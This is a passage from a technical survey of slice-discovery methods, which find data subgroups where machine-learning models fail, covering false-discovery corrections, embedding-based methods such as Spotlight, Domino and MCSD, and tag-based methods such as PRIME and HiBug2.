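The scan can also combine several values of one attribute, as in "Hispanic or Black". An attribute with 20 values has more than a million such subsets, but the program can find the best one without trying them all. For a fixed $q$, the best subset contains exactly the values whose members add a positive amount to the score. Each value adds a positive amount over only one range of $q$, so 20 values give at most 40 endpoints, and the program needs to check only the intervals between them. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional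 Biases* (2023) uses this method in a related scan. With several attributes, the program improves the subset for one attribute at a time until the score stops rising, so it may miss the best combination.

### False discoveries

Testing more slices raises the chance of a false alarm. If eight harmless slices are tested independently, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging its slice, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%.

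Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that a large minimum support and a manual check of the top results make false discoveries unlikely. Whether this is true depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time in every one of 1,000 slices, and each slice contains 50 people. On average, about three slices will have a measured error rate of 24% or more. With 325 people per slice, which is 1% of the census data, the worst slice would have a measured rate of about 15%. The larger minimum reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and someone checking the list could easily think of an explanation for a slice that is there by chance.

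The simplest remedy is to search for slices in one part of the data and test the worst of them on another. In the example with 50 people per slice, the error rates of the three bad slices would fall back to about 10% on new data. Slices with a real problem would usually look somewhat less severe too, because the search tends to pick slices that look worse by chance. A developer who retests ten slices has to allow for ten tests instead of 1,000. Splitting the data leaves less of it for the search, so rare groups may fall below the minimum support.

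Without a second sample, the developer can make the test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error level by the number of tests, as in the sampling methods for neural networks. With 1,000 tests and a 5% level, a slice needs a p-value below 0.00005. This limits the chance of even one false discovery, but it can miss many real problems.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported slices that are false. It sorts the $m$ slices by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the last slice whose p-value is no larger than its position in the list times $\alpha/m$. It reports that slice and all those before it. If $\alpha$ is 5%, about one in 20 reported slices may be false, which is often acceptable for a list that someone will investigate further.

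Slice Finder uses α-investing, which doesn't require the number of tests to be known in advance. The method starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. Slice Finder risks its entire allowance on each test, so it tests larger slices first to improve the chance of early discoveries. In the census experiment, Chung and colleagues found α-investing slightly more accurate than the other two corrections.

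Slice Finder misapplies the method by first discarding slices with small effect sizes, then testing only the rest on the same data. A harmless slice reaches the test only if chance has made it look bad, so its p-value tends to be too small. The number of tests should include every slice the program screened, just as the neural-network methods should count every region they try.

Bias scan uses simulation to account for the entire search. It generates artificial outcomes from the model's predicted probabilities, as if the model were unbiased, then repeats the search and records the highest score. It does this many times and compares the real score with the recorded ones. The 43% figure for the loan table is likewise the chance that the worst of all the slices would look at least as bad as the one found.

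### What the model does inside a slice

An error rate doesn't show which predictions the model makes in a slice or what they depend on. MUSE, the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues from the first section, can describe both with its nested rules. The user can choose the attributes for the outer rules, such as sex and age.

MUSE searches for the set of rules with the highest total score across five goals. The score rewards rules that match the model's outputs and cover many cases, and penalises rules that are long, apply to the same cases as other rules, or use the same attributes in the inner and outer conditions. The experiments allowed at most 20 rules and five outer conditions. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but the search is guaranteed to find one that scores at least about one fifth of the maximum.

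On health records of 33,000 people, MUSE described a neural network that predicted depression. The description matched about 80% of the network's outputs with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the alternatives needed at least 20 conditions to do as well.

Lakkaraju and colleagues then asked people five questions about how the model would classify patients. Thirty-three participants each saw one of three explanations: MUSE's, an unordered list of rules, or an ordered list in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. Another 11 saw versions of MUSE's explanation tailored to the question.

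| Explanation | Correct answers | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, tailored to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Unordered rules | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Ordered rules | 83.7% | 368.5 |

The differences in time are large, but those in accuracy are less certain. If Lakkaraju and colleagues divided the 33 participants equally, MUSE's lead over the unordered rules was about three answers out of 55. They don't report a significance test. In a separate survey, all 12 participants preferred MUSE to LIME for answering such questions.

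The study counted an answer as correct if it followed from the explanation, so it tested whether people could read the rules, not whether they could predict the network's outputs or find its errors. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the rules don't match its behavior.

Even a perfect match on recorded data can mislead. In the loan table, the rule "approve if income is at least 100" reproduces all 16 of the model's predictions. But in Godfrey and colleagues' hypothetical figures, the model would approve one of the European men at 78 and refuse a young Black man until his income reached 105. No applicant in the table has an income that would reveal either exception.

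The cause may also lie in the training data, which some tools divide into slices. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of an income dataset that lists federal employees, most of them men, with their household income instead of their own. A model trained on it would predict high incomes for men too often. For each slice, the tools estimate how much the difference in errors between men and women would shrink if the model were trained without that slice. A developer who saw a large reduction for male federal employees would know to look for the mistake there.

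### Why a complete search is hard

Searching for a bad slice is a form of machine learning, because the condition that defines the slice also predicts where the model will be wrong. In the loan table, the rule "expect an error if the applicant is a man" catches all three errors, but it also flags six of the 13 correct outputs. If the errors as a group count as much as the correct outputs as a group, the rule is 77% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

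Excess errors measure the same thing. If $e$ is the overall error rate, then

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,\text{gap}(S) = e(1-e)\big[P(S \mid \text{error}) - P(S \mid \text{correct})\big]$$

The term in brackets is the share of errors that fall in the slice minus the share of correct outputs that do. The slice with the most excess errors is therefore the one whose condition best predicts errors when errors and correct outputs get equal total weight.

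Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied an auditor who has to find a subgroup with an unusual rate of false positives or of positive decisions, if a sufficiently large and severe case exists. They proved that this task is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning over the same class of subgroups, which makes auditing hard.

Agnostic learning means finding a good rule in a class without assuming that any rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Weak agnostic learning only requires a rule slightly better than guessing, provided that some rule in the class beats guessing by a set margin. No known algorithm does this efficiently in the worst case, even when the rules are simple conjunctions such as "male and aged 30 to 50". An efficient auditor would make this possible, since one could treat the labels of any such learning problem as a model's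 errors and use the auditor to find a bad subgroup.

The result is about worst-case computing time, not the amount of data, so it doesn't contradict the exhaustive searches by SliceLine and DivExplorer. Those searches finish because they consider only slices above a minimum support, and real datasets often have few enough of these to check. But the searches are complete only for the chosen attributes, cut points, minimum support and number of conditions. If a faster search that doesn't check every slice finds nothing, a bad slice may still exist.

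The choice of attributes is often the most important limit. If a lender's model fails on self-employed applicants and no column records employment, a complete search over sex, age and ethnicity can't identify that group. Collections of photographs often have no attribute columns, so methods for images have to form groups from what a network has learned.

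## Finding groups of errors in learned representations

Photographs and sound recordings are long lists of numbers, with no columns for properties such as a speaker's accent. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and twelve seconds of brain activity, sampled 200 times a second at 19 electrodes, contains 45,600. A threshold on one of these numbers doesn't pick out a group that a person would recognise, because properties like accent are patterns across many numbers. Someone has to annotate the data for these properties before anyone can use them to count errors.

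*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. These models often made errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The drain is visible in the image, but the dataset's records may not mention it.

Methods for this kind of data rely on the assumption that inputs with similar embeddings have similar meanings, rather than on attributes. An embedding is a list of numbers, so a program can measure the distance between two photographs as if they were points on a map. A region is a condition on the embedding, such as "within this distance of this point". A program can check that condition for any image, but people can't interpret it, so someone still has to look at the images in the region and work out what they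 share.

### Spotlight: a neighbourhood with high loss

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searched the final hidden layer of the tested network, which holds the numbers from which the network computes its output. A spotlight has a centre $\mu$ and a precision $\tau$, which makes it narrower as it grows. An image with embedding $z_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau\,\lVert z_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0)$$

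so the weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The program looks for the spotlight with the highest weighted average loss, provided that the weights add up to at least a chosen size $S$:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

For example, suppose nine images have embeddings at the integers 0 to 8 on a line, and the model is wrong on those at 1, 5, 6 and 7. With $\tau = 0.5$, a spotlight centred on 6 gives the errors at 5, 6 and 7 weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the average loss is 1. A spotlight centred on 1 also covers the correct outputs at 0 and 2, so the average falls to 0.5. A narrower spotlight could cover only the error at 1 and have an average loss of 1, but a minimum size of 2 rules this out. To find further groups, the program reduces the losses of the images already covered and searches again.

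d'Eon and colleagues tried this on a network that predicted gender from photographs of faces. Separate spotlights found faces in profile, young children, shadowed faces, dark-skinned faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The program had no access to labels for age or race, which d'Eon and colleagues used afterwards to confirm the demographic differences. On Amazon reviews, a spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English consistently labelled negative.

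These regions are partly model-centric, because a spotlight groups inputs that the tested network represents in nearly the same way, and two inputs with the same final-layer embedding must get the same output. But the regions also depend on labelled data, which is used to compute the losses.

The network's own embedding can also hide a failure. In an example from d'Eon and colleagues, a network tells land birds from water birds by the background. Its embedding would mostly encode backgrounds, so a spotlight could hardly separate the two kinds of bird.

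### Domino: clusters that share an error

Domino divides all the data into clusters, using a Gaussian mixture model. This assumes that each cluster $j$ has a typical embedding with some spread around it. Domino also gives each cluster its own mix of true labels $y$ and predicted labels $\hat y$, then adjusts the clusters to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,\big[P(y_i \mid j)\,P(\hat y_i \mid j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

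The user sets $\gamma$. A high value favours clusters with consistent errors, and a low value favours clusters of similar images.

Suppose two clusters of equal size contain only photographs of blond people, and the model outputs "blond" for 80% of cluster A and 20% of cluster B. The embedding of one photograph is 100 times as probable under A as under B, but the model outputs "not blond" for it, which is four times as probable under B. With $\gamma = 1$, the photograph is 25 times as likely to belong to A as to B. With $\gamma = 10$, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor of 4 becomes $4^{10}$, or about a million, so the photograph is about 10,000 times as likely to belong to B as to A.

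Such a high setting is less extreme than it looks because embeddings have many dimensions. Domino usually compresses them to 128. If the clusters have equal spreads, an image at the centre of A and one standard deviation from the centre of B in every dimension is $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$, times as probable under A as under B. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that simply adding the loss to the embedding as an extra dimension often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

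Domino fits 25 clusters and reports those where the mix of predicted labels differs most from the mix of true labels. This measure could miss a cluster where the model labels as many blond people "not blond" as it labels other people "blond", since the two mixes would match. Domino starts each cluster with images that nearly all have the same combination of true and predicted label, to keep different kinds of error apart.

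Domino then retrieves a caption using CLIP's shared embeddings of images and text. It subtracts the average embedding of the class from the average embedding of the slice and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. If the class average were (3, 0) and the slice average were (3, 2), the difference would be (0, 2). A phrase at (0, 1) would then score 2, and one at (1, 0) would score 0.

Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP or a similar network and needs only the outputs of the tested model. Two models with identical outputs would therefore produce identical slices, even if they worked differently inside. The result is data-centric because it shows that errors are common among images that another network represents as similar, and the tested model may represent those images quite differently.

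### A direction of failure

A condition that defines a bad slice also predicts where the model will be wrong, as the previous section explained. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, train such a predictor directly. For each class, they take labelled images that the model hasn't trained on and fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups with a flat boundary and tries to leave a wide gap between them. If $c_i$ is 1 when the model is right about image $i$ and −1 when it is wrong, the SVM minimises

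$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - c_i(w \cdot z_i + b)\big)$$

The first term favours a wide gap. The second penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets the balance between the two. The vector $w$ points towards the correct outputs, so $-w$ is the direction of failure.

Suppose the embedding of a photograph has two numbers, one that tracks sex and one that tracks lighting. Among photographs of old people, the model is right about two men at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and wrong about two women at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). With $C = 1$, the SVM's best solution is $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, which ignores lighting. A new photograph at (−0.5, 0.8) scores −0.5, so the SVM predicts an error.

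If the model instead failed on both very dark and very bright photographs, no flat boundary could separate the two extremes from the middle. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only the most prominent failure in each class. They judge how consistent that failure is by checking how well the SVM predicts errors on images it was not trained on.

They also use CLIP's embeddings rather than those of the network being tested. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few old women in that data, so it may embed them differently from old women in new photographs. When they trained an SVM on the network's own embeddings instead, it gave much the same ranking as the network's confidence. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, CLIP's embeddings also recovered planted slices better than the tested model's own. The difference was much smaller where the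 model relied on a misleading feature, probably because the model's own embeddings then contained that feature.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a network to label faces from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, as old or young. They gave it four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Its accuracy was 54% on old women, 57% on young men, and at least 90% on the other two groups. Old women and young men made up a third of the data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors.

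The unaltered dataset showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Women made up 39.5% of the old faces but 55% of the model's mistakes on them, so the model was wrong about old women almost twice as often as about old men.

Jain and colleagues also studied a model that detects fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Among patients without fluid, the SVM mostly flagged images taken from front to back, which hospitals can use when a patient is too ill to stand. The published percentages imply that the model was about 82% accurate on those images and 91% accurate on the rest.

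These conditions include the correct label. The model fails on photographs of old women and young men, so someone who doesn't know a woman's age can't tell whether her photograph is in a failing region. The model's output can help, because "young" for a woman could be the typical error. But the region then identifies only a kind of output that may be wrong, and a developer would have to measure separately how often it is.

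### MCSD: high loss among near neighbours

Data often lie along a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space. Straight-line distance can mislead there, just as two houses on opposite banks of a river may be close together but far apart by road. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, introduced MCSD (Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery), which the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published in 2026. MCSD approximates the roads by linking each image to its ten nearest neighbours. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if image $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice $S$ is

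$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

This is the average number of an image's ten neighbours that are also in the slice, so it can't exceed 10.

MCSD gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\alpha$ is the largest share of them that the slice may contain. The images with the highest weights form the slice. The choice of $\lambda$ matters, as an example with two neighbours per image and three images per slice shows:

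| Candidate slice | Errors | Links | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Loose group, mostly wrong | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 | 10 |
| Tight group, all correct | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 12 |

MCSD selects unrelated errors if $\lambda$ is too low, and similar images that the model gets right if $\lambda$ is too high. In their case studies, Yu and colleagues therefore tried seven values and chose the one that gave the most compact slice among those with clearly poor performance. For classifiers, this meant accuracy at least 15 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy.

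MCSD normally takes its embeddings from CLIP for images and from BERT, an earlier language model, for text. It uses nothing from the tested model except the loss on each input, so its slices are data-centric too. But it can handle tasks other than classification, such as finding pedestrians in a street scene.

### Measuring coherence without labels

Researchers previously tested whether a slice was coherent by comparing it with slices they had planted or annotated. Yu and colleagues object that this approach depends on the annotations and misses any pattern that nobody thought to record. They propose compactness as a measure that doesn't need annotations.

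To support their use of compactness, they compared broad groups in CelebA with narrower ones, using random samples of 150 images from each group because compactness depends on a slice's size. Compactness increased every time they narrowed a group by hair colour or sex, rising from 0.07 for the whole dataset to 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. Variance, a measure based on straight-line distance, should have fallen each time, but it was higher for blond men than for blond people in general. On a benchmark of planted slices, ranking four discovery methods by compactness also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the planted labels.

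This is good evidence that familiar categories tend to be compact, but not that people can name what a compact group has in common. Near-duplicate photographs would also score highly for compactness, while photographs of people wearing glasses might form a clear category but be scattered because the faces differ in other ways. MCSD had the highest compactness in every comparison, but this is weak evidence that its slices are more meaningful, since compactness is part of what it maximises. Its better recovery of planted slices is more convincing.

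### Accuracy on the discovered slices

Yu and colleagues compared the methods on models trained for several tasks. They used each method to find slices in one set of data and measured accuracy on another, so chance patterns in the first set can't explain the drops. The figures for street scenes are average precision, which measures how well a model detects objects.

| Inputs | All | Spotlight | Domino | MCSD |
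|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, blond | 76.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Faces, not blond | 98.2% | 65.9% | 82.1% | 75.7% |
| X-rays, ill | 45.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| X-rays, healthy | 91.0% | 64.9% | 88.4% | 63.3% |
| Comments, toxic | 61.2% | 48.6% | 56.1% | 25.2% |
| Comments, not toxic | 90.9% | 91.0% | 87.9% | 60.8% |
| Street scenes, pedestrians | 71.4% | 57.3% | – | 53.8% |
| Street scenes, traffic lights | 69.2% | 46.3% | – | 57.3% |

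Spotlight found the worst slice in four of the eight rows, but on non-toxic comments its slice was no worse than average. It ran on CLIP and BERT embeddings here, so these results don't show how it performs on the tested model's own embeddings.

The samples suggest what the examples in each of MCSD's slices have in common. The blond people were all men, while just over half of those in Domino's slice were. The people who aren't blond were women in photographs with a vintage look. The pedestrians and traffic lights were in night scenes. The X-rays showed frontal views of ill patients and side views of healthy ones, and the toxic comments mostly expressed positive attitudes towards minorities.

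Each accuracy is measured on a slice, which may not match the region its name suggests. A slice of night scenes may contain only the hardest ones, and accuracy on all night scenes would then be higher. In Jain and colleagues' X-ray study, 60% of the images that the SVM flagged were taken from front to back, but the SVM flagged only 44% of all images taken that way. As with concept-based explanations, a developer still has to measure the error gap on images that match the name. This was possible for "taken from front to back" because the X-ray dataset records the position, but CelebA has no label for vintage photographs.

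The tested models were small by current standards, and most of the datasets are old, so these groups are mainly of historical interest. But the algorithms don't depend on model size.

### Where distance misses the meaning

A small but important feature may hardly affect an embedding. Suppose a chest drain changes one number in an X-ray's embedding by 2, while 100 other numbers vary for unrelated reasons, each with an average squared difference of 1 between two images. The typical distance between two X-rays is then $\sqrt{100} = 10$ if both or neither show a drain, and $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.2$ if only one does. Near neighbours would match on whether they show a drain only slightly more often than chance.

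A spotlight has the same width in every direction, so it couldn't isolate the patients without drains. An SVM with enough examples could give its weight to the one useful number. d'Eon and colleagues describe the link between distance and meaning as an emergent property that they don't fully understand. On a question-answering dataset, they found little structure in their spotlights beyond broad topics.

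One answer is to use a better embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues used doctors' reports to train embeddings for X-rays and brain recordings, which should give more influence to features that doctors mention. Another answer is to repeat the search with different embeddings. When Yu and colleagues tried embeddings from two other networks, accuracy on MCSD's slices of blond people was 29% and 33%, close to the original 34%, and the sampled images again looked coherent. Such agreement makes it less likely that a group results from the quirks of one network, but all of the networks may miss the same subtle feature.

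### Settings chosen by hand

All three methods that search for groups require the user to choose a group size or a number of clusters. Domino may merge separate failures if there are too few clusters, or split one failure into several if there are too many. d'Eon and colleagues chose their spotlight sizes by inspection, settling on 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. Small spotlights showed no clear pattern, and large ones included too much.

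The choice of slice size also affects how serious a failure looks. When Yu and colleagues let MCSD's slice of blond people grow from 1% of the data to 30%, the model's accuracy on the slice rose from 19% to 68%. Accuracy on a slice therefore means little without the slice's size, and a developer comparing two models should use the same size for both. Yu and colleagues set the size by experience and leave a better method to future work.

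Failure directions avoid this choice by using the SVM's boundary, but they rely on a single flat boundary describing the errors well.

### Failing, hard or mislabelled

Sorting inputs by loss often brings up labelling mistakes first. The highest-loss Amazon reviews were almost all mislabelled, including one that called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. Looking for a neighbourhood of errors helps exclude such mistakes when they are scattered, but not when annotators make the same mistake repeatedly. Domino's slice of people who aren't blond included women who looked blond, so the model may have been right about some of them.

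A group can also be hard for any model. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one group that Spotlight found showed people at work, and the label could refer to the person, the task or an object. Jain and colleagues added noise to half of their ImageNet test images. Accuracy was 48.9% overall and 43.0% on the noisy images. Their SVMs detected the noise, as they had the misleading link between age and sex. Jain and colleagues did not expect extra training on the noisy images to help, because the images were simply harder. The front-to-back X-rays could be either kind of group. The model may use the position as a sign of illness, or it may do worse because such images are usually less clear.

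A developer can begin to separate these cases by asking several people to relabel the slice without seeing the original labels. If they agree with one another but not with the original labels, those labels are probably wrong. If they disagree with one another, the inputs are ambiguous. If they agree with the original labels, the model has failed on inputs that people can classify. The developer can also compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, as bias scan does for named attributes.

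## Describing failing groups in words and concepts

Domino forms its clusters first, then retrieves a caption for each. Some newer methods instead start by giving every image tags, such as "black" or "branch", then search for combinations of tags with high error rates, much as SliceLine searches the columns of a table. The tags therefore both define and describe each group.

The main argument for starting with tags is that images fitting the same description may lie far apart in an embedding. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, measured this with CLIP on the CelebA faces, which come with 40 labelled attributes. The average distance between two random photographs was 9.49. For pairs that shared at least five attributes it was 8.89, and such a pair was further apart than a random pair 34% of the time. A cluster is therefore likely to miss some images that fit a description and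 include others that don't. Captions for such clusters can be useless, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) mention in *HiBug2*.

### Features from a second network

Barlow, an earlier method from Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, leaves the naming to people. It takes its features from a separate "robust" network, whose training minimises the loss under the worst small change to each image:

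$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell(h_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

The features of such a network are easier to interpret. Altering a photograph to strengthen one feature makes recognisable parts such as a buckle appear, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network mostly produces noise.

For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about the tested model's errors. It then trains a decision tree with at most three levels to separate errors from correct outputs, so each leaf is a region defined by thresholds on a few features. To name a feature, people look at the images where it is strongest, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of those images altered to strengthen it.

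Singla and colleagues applied this to an ordinary network that misclassified 31% of the purses in ImageNet. One feature seemed to respond to buckles. The published figures imply that the network was wrong on 42% of the purses where this feature was weak and 21% of the others. When the network labelled an image "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a dog breed, it was wrong 32% of the time if a feature resembling a dog collar was weak and 16% of the time otherwise. A user could apply this second rule without knowing the correct label, because it starts from the network's output. All of these rates come from the network's training images and may differ on new ones.

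The threshold defines the region exactly, but the word "buckle" is a viewer's interpretation. In a study with 312 paid workers, more than 800 of 1,200 features scored above the midpoint for ease of understanding. Ten of 14 machine-learning practitioners could describe the features in both classes they examined. The other four had trouble with at least one class, for example because a feature combined sky and wires.

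### Testing combinations of tags

PRIME uses a tagging model to list what appears in each photograph. For each class $c$, it discards rare tags, which leaves about 100, and tries every combination of up to four. Let $A_c$ be the model's accuracy on the class and $A_S$ its accuracy on images of that class that have every tag in the set $S$. PRIME reports $S$ if enough images have all the tags and

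$$A_S \le A_c - a \quad\text{and}\quad A_{S \setminus \{t\}} \ge A_S + b_n \;\text{ for every tag } t \in S$$

The first condition requires the group to be hard, and the second requires it to be minimal, meaning that dropping any tag gives a clearly easier group. The margin $b_n$ is usually 10 percentage points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

On Living17, a dataset of 17 kinds of animal, one model was 86.2% accurate on apes but only 41.9% accurate on black apes hanging from branches. On new images, its accuracy was:

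| Tags in the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| hang, branch, black | 41.2% |
| hang, branch | 56.3% |
| hang, black | 56.3% |
| branch, black | 54.7% |
| hang | 70.1% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| black | 73.2% |

Dropping any one of the three tags raises accuracy by more than 13 points. If accuracy for "branch, black" had been 43%, PRIME would have rejected the set of three, because adding "hang" would have barely lowered accuracy.

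A search this large can also produce groups by chance. In the Living17 experiment, a group needed at least 30 images and an accuracy drop of at least 30 points. If the model were equally accurate on all apes, about one in 70,000 groups of 30 images would show that drop by chance. But 100 tags form about four million combinations of up to four, so nearly 60 groups would meet both thresholds by chance if every combination had 30 images and the results were independent. The real number is probably lower, since most combinations are much rarer. Rezaei and colleagues tested their 132 groups on new images, and about 86% still showed a drop of at least 25 points.

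### HiBug2's attributes and slices

A search over tags can find only failures that the tags can describe. Chen and colleagues object that earlier methods mostly described the main object and neglected the background and image quality. Their program, HiBug2, uses OpenAI's GPT models to choose attributes for a particular task. It looks for gaps in the training data by prompting GPT to describe how pairs of images differ. It also looks for difficulties inherent in the task by prompting GPT to list features that could cause errors, such as details that make two classes look alike.

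GPT then proposes a fixed list of tags for each attribute, extends the list after seeing some of the images, and gives every image one tag per attribute. This avoids overlaps like those in HiBug, the program's predecessor, which used "young", "teens" and "12" as separate ages.

HiBug2 searches combinations of tags that apply to at least ten images. For combinations of four attributes, its search was about 510 times as fast as checking every possibility. HiBug2 then removes any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice containing it.

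Chen and colleagues counted a slice defined by three tags as an error slice if the model scored at least 0.2 below its overall performance. Across five classes of bear, they found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a small network, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, both vision-language models. The counts are not adjusted for chance. If a model is 78% accurate everywhere, about one in 20 slices of ten images will still meet the definition.

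The slices also overlap, so they don't represent separate faults. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated error slices.

Different models can also fail on the same slices. For four models that detect cars and pedestrians, the tenth of slices where each performed worst overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 31% for the three bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues infer that the detection failures happen mainly because the task is difficult. If so, the tags describe hard images more than the faults of any one detector.

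They argue that occasional tagging mistakes hardly affect a slice's average performance. This is reasonable for large slices with scattered mistakes, but two wrong tags could matter in a slice of ten images. GPT may also mislabel the same blurred or cluttered images that the tested model gets wrong.

### Slices outside the validation set

HiBug2 also proposes slices that the available data may not cover. One method replaces a tag in a known error slice with the most similar tag for the same attribute, according to CLIP. The other asks GPT for combinations likely to cause errors, without telling it anything about the tested model.

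On the slices from tag substitution, performance was below the overall level by 7.6% for bears, 34.5% for human poses and 64.6% for object detection. On the slices GPT suggested, the drops were 18.4%, 27.2% and 18.0%, respectively. GPT had no information about the models, so its success suggests that many of these inputs are hard in general.

For repair, Chen and colleagues chose extra training images from the worst slices and compared the results with those from HiBug and from random images. The figures are averages over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

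| Task | Before | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear classification | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Pose estimation | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Object detection | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

More than half of the improvement in bear classification came from having more data of any kind, whereas nearly all of the improvement in object detection came from choosing the right images, since random ones hardly helped.

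### Relations between objects

Some failures depend on how objects relate to one another. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't convey that a person is blocking the view of the bicycle, and simple tags can't easily express "a dumpster that looks like a truck". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole phrases like these as hypotheses. A language model suggests some from its general knowledge of the task and builds others from captions of image regions.

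A vision-language model then examines each object and answers whether the hypothesis fits. The program uses the model's internal scores for the two answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, to compute

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Scores of 2 and 0 give a match of 0.88. If a hypothesis describes a real failure, errors should become more common as the match gets stronger. GH-ESD therefore sorts the objects that score above 0.5, moves a window along the list, and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2.

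This test is easy to pass because one window is enough. Suppose five objects have matches of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the detector is wrong only on the last. That single error produces a slope of 2, ten times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which worked about as well and is easier to defend because it can also correct for the number of hypotheses.

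GH-ESD was tested on errors that experts had sorted into known groups. The usual measure, Precision@10, is the share of a discovered slice's ten best-fitting examples that belong to the matching known group. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63. GH-ESD also used far fewer descriptions. Of its 102 hypotheses, 74% were relevant to a known group, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both generated GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged relevance, so it may have favoured phrases like its own.

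Used alone, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62, while those from the images scored 0.21. Much of the method's success therefore comes from general knowledge about what usually makes objects hard to detect.

Logical rules can also express relations between objects. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera turn each image into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and their relative positions. A rule-learning program then looks for short rules that fit the misclassified images but not the others.

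### Descriptions from outside the model

Each of these descriptions comes from something other than the tested model, such as a robust network, a tagger or a language model. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that Barlow's features may be attributes of the data that the tested network doesn't use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an outside model's description may misidentify the source of an error and may add that model's own biases. For a group of misclassified women in CelebA, one captioning method returned the keyword "native" and Domino returned "man".

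Despite this objection, the descriptions are still useful for locating failures. The ape classifier was wrong on most new images of black apes hanging from branches. But the tags don't show whether the cause was the animal's posture, its dark fur against the leaves, or something untagged.

### Concepts inside the model

Konforti and colleagues respond by building the concepts into the model. In a concept-bottleneck model, a concept encoder converts an image into probabilities $\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_k$ that each of $k$ named concepts is present, and a label predictor computes the class from those probabilities alone. A developer can intervene on a concept by replacing its predicted value with 0 or 1 and running the label predictor again.

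CB-SLICE first uses interventions to find the concepts that most affect the output. If $\hat y$ is the original distribution of class probabilities and $\hat y_{\hat c_i = v}$ the distribution after setting concept $i$ to $v$, the expected change is

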